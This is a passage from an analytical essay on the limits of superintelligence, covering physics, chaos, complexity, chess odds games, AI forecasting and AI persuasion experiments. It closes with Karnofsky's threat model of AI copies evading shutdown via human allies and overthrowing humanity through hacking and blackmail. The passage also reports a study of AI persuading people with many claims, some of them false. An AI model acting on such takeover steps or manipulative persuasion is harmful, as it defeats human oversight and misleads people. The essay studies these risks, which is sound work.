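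Energy supply could also limit an AI. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need far more energy than civilisation has. This conclusion depends on how much computing a superintelligence would need. Sharma calculates that the world's energy supply, at a realistic efficiency for current hardware, could power computing equivalent to about two billion human brains, give or take a factor of ten. Data centres of all kinds currently use about 0.24% of that supply.

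### The fastest possible computer

A different limit applies to speed. According to the *Margolus–Levitin bound*, a physical system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least

*t* = π*ħ* / 2*E*

to change into a clearly different state. Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. Since a logical operation has to change something, a computer with energy *E* can carry out at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't help, because each one then runs proportionally slower.

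Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. By *E* = *mc*², it contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. NVIDIA gives a top speed of 5 × 10^16 operations a second for a single Rubin chip working on 4-bit numbers, which is 34 orders of magnitude lower.

No usable computer is likely to come near Lloyd's figure. A computer that reached it would have to convert all of its mass to energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, removing those errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the maximum by three orders of magnitude for calculations run in parallel, and by nine for calculations run one after another.

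Lloyd also considers a computer in which each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit. It could perform about 10^40 operations a second, still 23 orders of magnitude more than Rubin. He stresses that there is no guarantee such a machine can be built. Small quantum devices already reach the physical bound by flipping single bits as fast as their energy allows, but whole computers fall far short of it.

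### Acting on the world

Energy conservation limits every action, but the limit is sometimes very loose. Putting one kilogram into a low orbit takes at least about 33 million joules, or 9 kilowatt-hours. That much electricity would cost an American factory about a dollar, while rocket companies charge more than a thousand dollars to launch a kilogram.

The Carnot limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is much tighter. If the engine takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and releases it at a lower temperature *T*₂, the limit is

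1 − *T*₂/*T*₁

again with temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 600°C and a river at 20°C it is 1 − 293/873, or about 66%. The best coal-fired power stations already manage nearly half, so a superintelligence could not get even 50% more electricity from the same steam. Solar power has more room for improvement. The sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, which puts the Carnot limit at 95%, and most solar panels convert less than a quarter of the light that reaches them.

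No signal can travel faster than light, which takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the earth along its surface. That is less than a person's reaction time, but an H100 chip goes through about 120 million clock cycles in that time. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one of those cycles, as Ho and colleagues point out. Each part of an AI spread across several continents would therefore have to make many decisions without input from the others.

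Experiments and construction take time too. Physics sets no general minimum for them, but many depend on slow physical or biological processes. Builders usually test concrete after it has hardened for 28 days. A trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that predicts the result. A faster thinker couldn't make the patients age faster, though it could design a better trial, run many at once or replace some of them with simulations.

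### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that it would see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that no real agent could do this because many systems are *chaotic*. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so even a forecaster with almost perfect information soon loses nearly all ability to predict it.

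A short formula shows how far ahead it is possible to see.

1. Let *d* be the error in the first measurement and *L* the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is *d*e^(*Lt*).
2. Let *D* be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.
3. The forecast fails when *d*e^(*Lt*) = *D*, which happens at

*t* = (1/*L*) ln(*D*/*d*).

If a better instrument makes *d* a thousand times smaller, it extends the forecast by only ln(1,000)/*L*, or about 6.9/*L*. For example, if errors double every day, *L* is 0.69 per day, so the new instrument adds about ten days, and a second thousandfold improvement adds about ten more.

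Heninger's example is pinball. Suppose the ball hits a round bumper almost head-on, with their centres 5 centimetres apart when they touch. If the ball is off course by a small distance *s*, it leaves the bumper at an angle that is wrong by about 2*s*/5. By the time the ball has rolled 10 centimetres to the next bumper, the error in the angle has added 4*s* to the original error, for a total of 5*s*.

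If each bounce multiplies the error by five and the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom (10^−10 metres), the error after 12 bounces is 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is almost the width of the ball, so nobody could say which way it would go next. A measurement a thousand times finer would add about four bounces. Even a perfect instrument would not add many more, because under quantum mechanics nobody can know both the position and the speed of an object exactly. For an 80-gram ball, this uncertainty alone would make the forecast fail after about 21 bounces.

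It's often unclear where the limit lies in a real system. Heninger and Johnson say weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the place give a better guess. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work in 1969 suggested an absolute limit of about two weeks. However, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports accurate "hindcasts", or forecasts of past weather, to at least 33 days. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions until the simulation matched what had happened. The same starting conditions helped less in a second weather model, so part of the gain came from cancelling mistakes in the first. Nobody can yet find such good starting conditions in advance, but the result suggests the two-week limit is less firm than it seemed.

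Some predictions about chaotic systems are still possible. We can predict that next July in Delhi will be wetter than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, but they add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

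An agent can also avoid needing the forecast. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader pointed out that an expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. Another said that a sensible AI would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things. In the example above, a player who could see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would be off by only about a centimetre after three bounces. If the player could correct the ball's course every three bounces, they would not need to predict 12 bounces ahead.

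A third reader went further and called chaotic systems "steerable", because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later. Steering works only if the agent can keep measuring the system and pushing it. Another participant noted that opponents who react quickly can cancel the effect and make themselves harder to predict by basing their decisions on random numbers.

The same disagreement arises over people. Heninger and Johnson found evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks of them. They think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable in principle, which might make people harder to manipulate. A reader replied that ordinary people already manipulate one another very successfully. A swindler doesn't need to predict the victim's thoughts days ahead, and can change the story whenever the victim becomes suspicious. Chaos may well prevent an AI from scripting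 someone's life years in advance, but it gives little protection against ordinary deception.

### How far thinking can replace data

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how much the forecaster has observed. Suppose a coin that may be biased has come up heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The best estimate is that it lands heads 60% of the time, with a typical error of about 5 percentage points. More thought about the same tosses will not reduce that error. Halving it would take another 300 tosses.

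Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used this kind of reasoning against Nick Bostrom's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter and gets better at doing so each time. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows is the effort put into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving. If effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence while difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate and there is no explosion.

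He then asks how hard it is to get better at prediction. An ideal forecaster uses Bayes' rule,

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*. Benthall finds four ways to improve.

- The forecaster can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better *prior*, the probability *P*(*H*) that it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. But it has no intelligent way to choose a better prior without data.
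- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

An AI that only rewrote its own code would eventually stop getting better at prediction. Benthall concludes that regulators should focus more on who controls data and hardware.

The ceilings are real, but Benthall doesn't show that any existing system is close to them, and he calls his case "not a decisive argument". He sets no upper limit on data, and an AI on the internet can collect a great deal. It can also choose what to observe, which can reduce the number of observations it needs. For example, to find one contaminated sample among 1,000, a tester can mix drops from half of them, test the mixture and keep halving, which takes at most ten tests, rather than check the samples one by one.

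In some fields, computing can replace observation entirely. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine who wins. We have no comparable rules for how a new drug will affect a liver, so an AI would need measurements, though existing ones may be enough. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century.

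### Problems that take too long to solve

An agent with perfect information may still lack the time to work out what to do. *Computational complexity theory* studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A set of 60 cities has about 7 × 10^79 possible routes. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, checking one route per operation, would take about 300 billion times the age of the universe to check them all.

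Some methods are better than checking every route, but nobody knows one that solves every case of this problem, or of thousands like it, without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, which would follow from the unproved conjecture that P does not equal NP. Such limits are less certain than the laws of thermodynamics. OpenAI's model has produced a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture of the same kind, but disproving that hypothesis would not by itself show that P equals NP.

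A few limits are certain. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Because the theorem concerns growth, it doesn't establish how hard the ordinary board is. It also doesn't stop a program like Stockfish from beating its opponents, since Stockfish can win without playing perfectly.

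These results rule out fast, exact solutions to the worst cases, but they often leave room for good solutions to the cases people meet. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method for the travelling salesman problem that always gives a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, as long as no detour is shorter than the direct path. Thirty years later, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. A superintelligence that planned deliveries would lose very little by being unable to solve every case exactly.

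Some problems seem to be hard in typical cases as well. Cryptographers look for these because a cipher is useless if an attacker can decrypt most messages. If they have chosen well, even a superintelligence could not break a good modern cipher by calculation, though it might still get the message by stealing the key.

### How well do people know the laws?

These limits all assume that the known laws of physics are right, and physicists have been overconfident about that before. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that most of the underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Physicists discovered radioactivity two years later, and developed relativity and quantum mechanics within a few decades.

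The physicist Sean Carroll makes a narrower claim, which is that people completely understand the laws underlying everyday life.

1. Everyday objects consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, which interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces.
2. Anything undiscovered that affected those objects would have to interact with these particles.
3. According to quantum field theory, the framework behind modern particle physics, anything that interacts with the particles strongly enough should also appear when they collide.
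4. Physicists have carried out a vast number of collisions and other precise tests, and have found nothing of the kind.
5. So any undiscovered particle or force is too heavy, too short-lived or too weak to affect everyday objects.

Carroll doesn't claim that physics is finished. Nobody knows what dark matter is or what happens inside a black hole. His argument also relies on quantum field theory, though that theory has passed extremely precise tests in the relevant range. Heninger and Johnson warn against trusting a theory outside the conditions in which it has been tested. An agent that created much more extreme conditions might find something new. But physicists have tested known physics very thoroughly under the conditions inside a living cell, a power station or a computer chip, and a superintelligence is unlikely to find a new force at work there.

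Physical law still leaves an agent a great deal to discover. In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws needed for the whole of chemistry, but that the equations were much too complicated to solve. Each electron has a property called spin, which has two basic states. An exact description of the spins of 300 electrons can require 2^300 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore rely on approximations and experiments.

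The medieval householder did not know the laws behind the air conditioner, but people can also be surprised when they do know the laws. Physicists have known the laws that govern electrons in solids since the 1920s. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found that certain ceramics, which usually conduct electricity badly, become superconductors at unexpectedly high temperatures, meaning that they carry electricity without resistance. Few physicists had thought of looking at ceramics, and forty years later they still do not agree on why this happens.

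## Do those limits make a superintelligence's strategies predictable?

Knowing the limits on what an agent can achieve isn't enough to predict what it will do. Suppose a burglar drove off two hours ago in a car that can't average more than 100 kilometres an hour. The police know he is within 200 kilometres, but a circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, and they can't work out where in it he is from the car's speed. Similarly, physical laws rule out some outcomes, but they aren't enough alone to predict how a superintelligence would reach any of the outcomes they allow.

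If the police also knew that the burglar wanted to leave the country and that the circle contained only one ferry port, they would know where to wait for him. Similarly, if people know an agent's goal and physics leaves only a few good ways to reach it, an agent clever enough to find those ways will use one of them. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because few shapes move quickly through water. On this view, greater intelligence could even make an agent's methods easier to guess, because the agent would make fewer odd mistakes.

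### Superhuman play that experts recognise

Ted Sanders supports this view with evidence from chess in his Effective Altruism Forum essay *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, such as a chess program, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) AlphaZero learned without human games, so it could have developed a completely different way to play, but it rediscovered openings that people had used for hundreds of years. It controlled the centre, guarded its king and attacked weaknesses, as human players do, but more effectively and consistently.

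Sanders thinks people learned little from it. The main lessons were to push the pawn in front of the king's rook a bit more often, and to worry less about giving up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces. He also looked at how accurately people had played in world championship matches over the years, and found no sudden improvement in the 2000s or 2010s, when computers had become much stronger than people.

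Sanders compares this to the history of ideas about the earth's shape. Greek philosophers thought it was a sphere, which was roughly right, and Newton later refined the idea by working out that it was slightly flattened. He expects a superintelligence to improve on human ideas in the same way. If people asked it how to make more paperclips, it would recommend good equipment, cheap metals, and factories near sources of energy and materials. If they asked for a fusion power plant, it would start from known ways of confining the hot fuel, run imperfect simulations, and plan experiments to find errors in the simulations.

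Yudkowsky replied in a comment that a smarter agent has a bigger advantage in more complicated and less well-known domains. A superintelligence could not beat a short computer program at tic-tac-toe, but 21st-century Russia could easily use tanks to conquer the 11th-century world, even though both populations are the same species. He considered chess much closer to tic-tac-toe than to war. If he is right, AlphaZero's play looks familiar because there is little left to discover in chess.

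Go is a useful test because it has far more possible positions than chess. Another commenter noted that the best Go programs play openings that people had thought were bad, such as invading a corner very early, and that human players have since adopted some of them. The commenter suggested ranking tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by richness and extrapolating, which counts against Sanders's conclusion. However, three games are weak evidence of a trend, and Go players came to understand many of the new moves after seeing them.

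A third commenter questioned whether richer domains favour the smarter side, since the benefits of extra intelligence might run out sooner in a complicated domain than in a simple one. A lottery is an extreme case, with millions of possible results and no better chance for the cleverest player than for anyone else. The commenter also removed Russia's industry from Yudkowsky's example. If 200 people arrived in the 11th century with only modern knowledge, it isn't obvious that they would conquer anything. They would first need to build mines and furnaces, and their neighbours would recognise much of that work, even if they could not guess what it was for.

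Both replies could be right, because the number of options matters less than how much useful structure people have missed. There is none to find in a lottery, but probably a great deal in biology. One reader of Sanders's essay noted that living things already consist of molecular machinery, and asked why an AI that wanted paperclips would use ordinary factories when it could build with such machinery instead. Sanders's advice on paperclips assumes that today's factories are close to the best possible design. His argument is stronger for steam power stations, which get fairly close to the Carnot limit. So physical limits are most useful for predicting an agent's methods where existing technology is already close to them.

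### Chess with a piece missing

Sanders also made the more exact claim that a large enough handicap would cancel AlphaZero's advantage. He put AlphaZero's strength at about 3,500 Elo and used grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 points. On his figures, losing the queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by 2,000 points to about 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2,500 would then score about 99.7% against it.

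Nobody seems to have tried this with AlphaZero, but Kaufman now helps to run a close substitute. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, and its developers have made versions for games in which it starts with a piece missing. Ordinary chess programs play these games badly because they choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly. When they are a queen down, they evaluate every move as losing, which gives them little basis for choosing the one that a person would find hardest to answer. The special versions are designed to play strong but human opponents, and the queen-odds version trained against a model of strong human players.

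Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a November 2025 test with prize money. Seventeen players, with an average rating of 2,166, played 31 games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for 22 points out of 31 and a performance rating of 2,321.

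People do much worse at blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. The table gives results from several handicap matches, with Leela's figures first.

| Leela plays without | Time for each player | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
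| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world | 14 points to 2 |
| Its queen, while the opponent gives up a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2,700 at blitz | 14 points to 20 |

The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports the match with Nakamura. Xiong's games come from a public challenge that Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Titled players played more than 400 games at the time limit in the table, and only Xiong succeeded, though he had a losing record on his first day.

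When the program starts without its queen and gets no knight in return, a player needs to be close to the strength of an international master (the title below grandmaster, typically rated about 2,400) to break even at blitz. If the break-even point is 2,300, a grandmaster rated 2,500 should score about 76%. So Sanders was right that a missing queen puts a strong grandmaster ahead. But he expected the grandmaster to crush the program "reliably", and he underestimated the program's blitz strength by about 800 rating points.

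Sanders did not say how long the games would be, which greatly affects the results. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 points better in blitz than in the slower games in Jerusalem. If extra time helped people as much at queen odds, the break-even point in a slow game would be about 1,700, close to Sanders's figure, though this extrapolates from one handicap to another. In one case, his exchange rate even overestimates Leela. With a rook at the traditional value of five pawns, Leela should have performed at 2,500 in Jerusalem, but it played nearly 200 points below that. The value of a piece therefore depends on how long the human has to think.

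Experts had also underestimated the effect of the special training. For decades, chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer. Shortly before Leela beat the grandmaster Joel Benjamin in a long game at knight odds, an international master who had looked at an older version's results gave it very little chance of winning even one game. Sanders may still be right about AlphaZero, since it never trained to play without its queen. But a limit observed in one program did not hold for a similar program trained differently.

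The odds games suggest that a winning strategy need not be hard to describe. Leela keeps the position so complicated that the human eventually makes a mistake. It often heads for closed positions, where the human's extra material is hard to use. The Jerusalem players could see what was happening, and Leela Chess Zero reports that a master could usually have understood the complications, given enough time. But the players still had to play almost perfectly to win. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97% on the chess site Lichess's scale, and some players lost with 90–92%. Knowing the strategy was not enough to stop it, because players also had to answer each threat before the clock ran out.

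### Whether long plans pay

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a different reason to expect recognisable strategies. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, but doubt that it will gain much from elaborate plans spanning many years.

1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict a complicated system, the more uncertain the result.
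2. Many real systems behave chaotically, so beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
3. Extra intelligence is therefore worth less in long-range planning than in short tasks such as designing a bridge or writing software.
4. People can use AI systems for the short tasks themselves.
5. So an AI with long-range plans of its own would have no overwhelming advantage over people with AI assistants.

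Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two ways to run a company. In the first, an AI adviser makes suggestions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how each would improve something people can measure. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a plan that pays off only at the end and has no "compact analysis" of why it is good. A chess program, for example, may give up its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply, and the only explanation may be an enormous tree of moves. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such plans work outside games, because too many branches depend on events that nobody can foresee.

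If they are right, the argument from missing concepts is much weaker, because strategies that can't be stated briefly would mostly fail. A sensible superintelligence would then take steps that each bring some visible benefit, and people could understand each step as it happened.

Some of their evidence is weak. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who went on to run large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They infer from this that long-range decisions demand less cognitive skill. But companies choose their leaders for many reasons, and we can learn very little about an agent far outside the human range by comparing groups of men less than half a standard deviation apart.

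Barak and Edelman also argue that training an AI to make long plans is hard. In reinforcement learning, a system that is rewarded only at the end of a task may rarely get there. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the system has a 60% chance of getting through ten steps but only a 0.6% chance of getting through a hundred. This is a real obstacle, but trainers can reduce it by rewarding partial progress or starting from a system that already makes few mistakes. When Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Developers now also use it to train language models for long tasks on computers.

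Research on human forecasters suggests that skill stays useful further ahead than those limits imply. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues of *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. They could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill does stop helping eventually, but in this study it made useful forecasts possible five times as far ahead.

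A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only *one* long plan that works, so showing that most long plans fail is not enough. Another reader pointed out that scientists often follow long plans successfully. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed the proof, though early on it was not at all obvious that the outline would be useful. But a mathematical problem stays the same while people work on it, whereas rivals and markets react, so the example fits research better than politics or war.

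Chaos also makes the agent itself harder to predict. Suppose a superintelligence gives up long plans and reviews its position every week in light of the news. To forecast what it will do ten weeks from now, an observer would first have to forecast ten weeks of news. So Barak and Edelman's argument is a reason to expect that people could understand each move when it comes, but not that they could predict the moves in advance.

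### Are people already close to the best possible forecasts?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but they reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. They argue that in some important fields no agent could do much better than people already do. In many fields, they think most of the remaining error in human judgement is *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world rather than from poor judgement. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

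Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody could find out anything more about it. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who says 70% will on average score

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22. No forecaster, however intelligent, can average below 0.21, so an ordinary one is already close to the limit.

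But suppose there is an opinion poll that most forecasters haven't read. It is equally likely to raise the probability to 95% or lower it to 45%. A forecaster who reads it can expect a score of about 0.15. The minimum possible error therefore depends on the forecaster's information, and the error that remains after people have done their best may still be reducible. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply written in 2026, makes a similar point about proteins. Human methods for predicting a protein's shape levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90%.

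The same reply warns against trusting confident statements about what machines will never do. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he said he would stake his life on Garry Kasparov beating Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won only 4–2, then lost the rematch the next year. Kasparov later argued that a person working with a program would beat the program alone, which seems to have stopped being true around 2013. These examples justify caution, but they can't show whether forecasting rewards skill, as chess does, or depends on chance, as a lottery does.

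Tournament results are more direct evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, compares AI forecasters with professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus for four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The AI forecasters did worse in every quarter, with relative scores of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. People were still ahead in February 2026, and Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

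The gap closed sooner than that, at least on some measures. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. In September AI systems came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a season-long forecasting contest, with people in third and fourth.

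Neither result is as clear as it sounds. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, accepts that AI is now close to human performance but says recent tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

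On some questions, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Dominus (2026) checked in *The copier line* whether anyone had improved on these prices. Among 500 forecasters with no skill beyond the market's, about 25 would seem to beat it by luck at the usual one-in-twenty standard. After allowing for this, Dominus found that no forecaster tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price. An AI system and the median of the superforecasters came closest. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result if the market is already near the limit, but we would also see it if nobody had yet built a good enough forecaster.

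Some AI companies say they beat the market. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. However, that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among many bettors a few will do extremely well by luck. A bettor can also choose only the questions where the price looks wrong, while a test such as ForecastBench also scores forecasts on the other questions.

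So the results do not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. AI could match the best people even if the ceiling were just above human performance. The tournaments also cover many subjects besides elections, and Narayanan and Kapoor allowed people to work in teams with software. An AI that kept widening its lead over such teams year after year would count strongly against their prediction.

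The methods of these AI forecasters are easy to understand. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the pope's travels. The forecaster who works with the company says that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and few people would bother with regular nasal sprays. Anyone can follow this reasoning, which uses no concepts that people lack.

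A planner has to know what would happen *if* it took a particular action, as well as what will happen anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Alexander's blog, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts thought in late 2026 that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, though they expected it to improve gradually. Success in forecasting tournaments therefore doesn't show that AI is equally good at choosing strategies.

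### AI against trained persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of Narayanan and Kapoor's other ceiling, on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Nobody was told whether their partner was human.

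The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average change in opinion, in points | How much further AI moved opinion |
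|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

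In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results count against the general claim that trained people are already about as persuasive as anything could be. But they don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing someone's mind about a policy is different from getting them to act against their own interests, and giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. The participants had also volunteered for the study and didn't know the persuaders. Outside the study, a voter might react differently to a friend, or might stop reading.

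The effects faded too. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that wanted lasting influence would probably have to keep talking to people, which would give them more chances to notice what it was doing.

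The researchers knew the AI's method because they had told it to persuade people by giving them information. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and was a better predictor than the number of *accurate* claims. Participants were also poor at noticing which claims were false.

Learning such a method through coaching helped the debaters little, if at all. For eight hours they used a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. Although they had a complete and readable account of the strategy that had beaten them, they could not type fast enough to use it.

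Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it made only about 12 claims per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. To remove that lead, the researchers only needed to know that it depended on saying a great deal very quickly. They did not need to predict any of the AI's arguments.

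## How can people reason about strategies they cannot state?

Capping the persuasive AI's speed weakened every argument it could make, but people don't always know of something that all of an agent's strategies depend on. Another approach is to ask what the agent could achieve with an ordinary strategy rather than its best one.

### What ordinary methods could achieve

Suppose the club player wants to know whether Stockfish could win a particular endgame. If she can win it herself against any defence, Stockfish can too, by her method or a better one. This gives her a *lower bound* on what Stockfish can do, even though she doesn't know how it would play.

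Holden Karnofsky makes this kind of argument about AI in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets superintelligence aside and imagines a system that can do whatever a remote worker can do from a computer. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that such systems would cooperate to overthrow humanity.

1. Training the system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations to train it and 10^14 operations a second to run one copy.
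2. The computing used for training could therefore run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each.
3. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number might grow into the billions.
4. Some copies could obtain servers that people would not be able to shut down, for example by recruiting human allies to rent property for them.
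5. From there, they could build or take over enough weapons to defeat everyone else.

Three hundred million is about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down Earth's civilisation over the internet. They would use methods people already use, such as trading, hacking and blackmail. If the argument works, people can see the danger without imagining a strategy they cannot describe, and a superintelligence could only do better.

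The numbers in steps 1 and 2 are uncertain. Karnofsky takes them from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, but his figure for running a copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. Her figure, with the same training run, would give 30 million copies. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies, but at a later date. The hardware would also be hard to overlook. At NVIDIA's rated speed, a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin chips could run about 1.6 million copies, so 300 million copies would need nearly 200 such data centres.

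Step 3 assumes there is enough profitable work for all the copies. The first thousand might make a lot of money by trading shares, but the next hundred million would compete with them for the same profits. Copies of one system may also share blind spots, and many experiments would take just as long with more copies.

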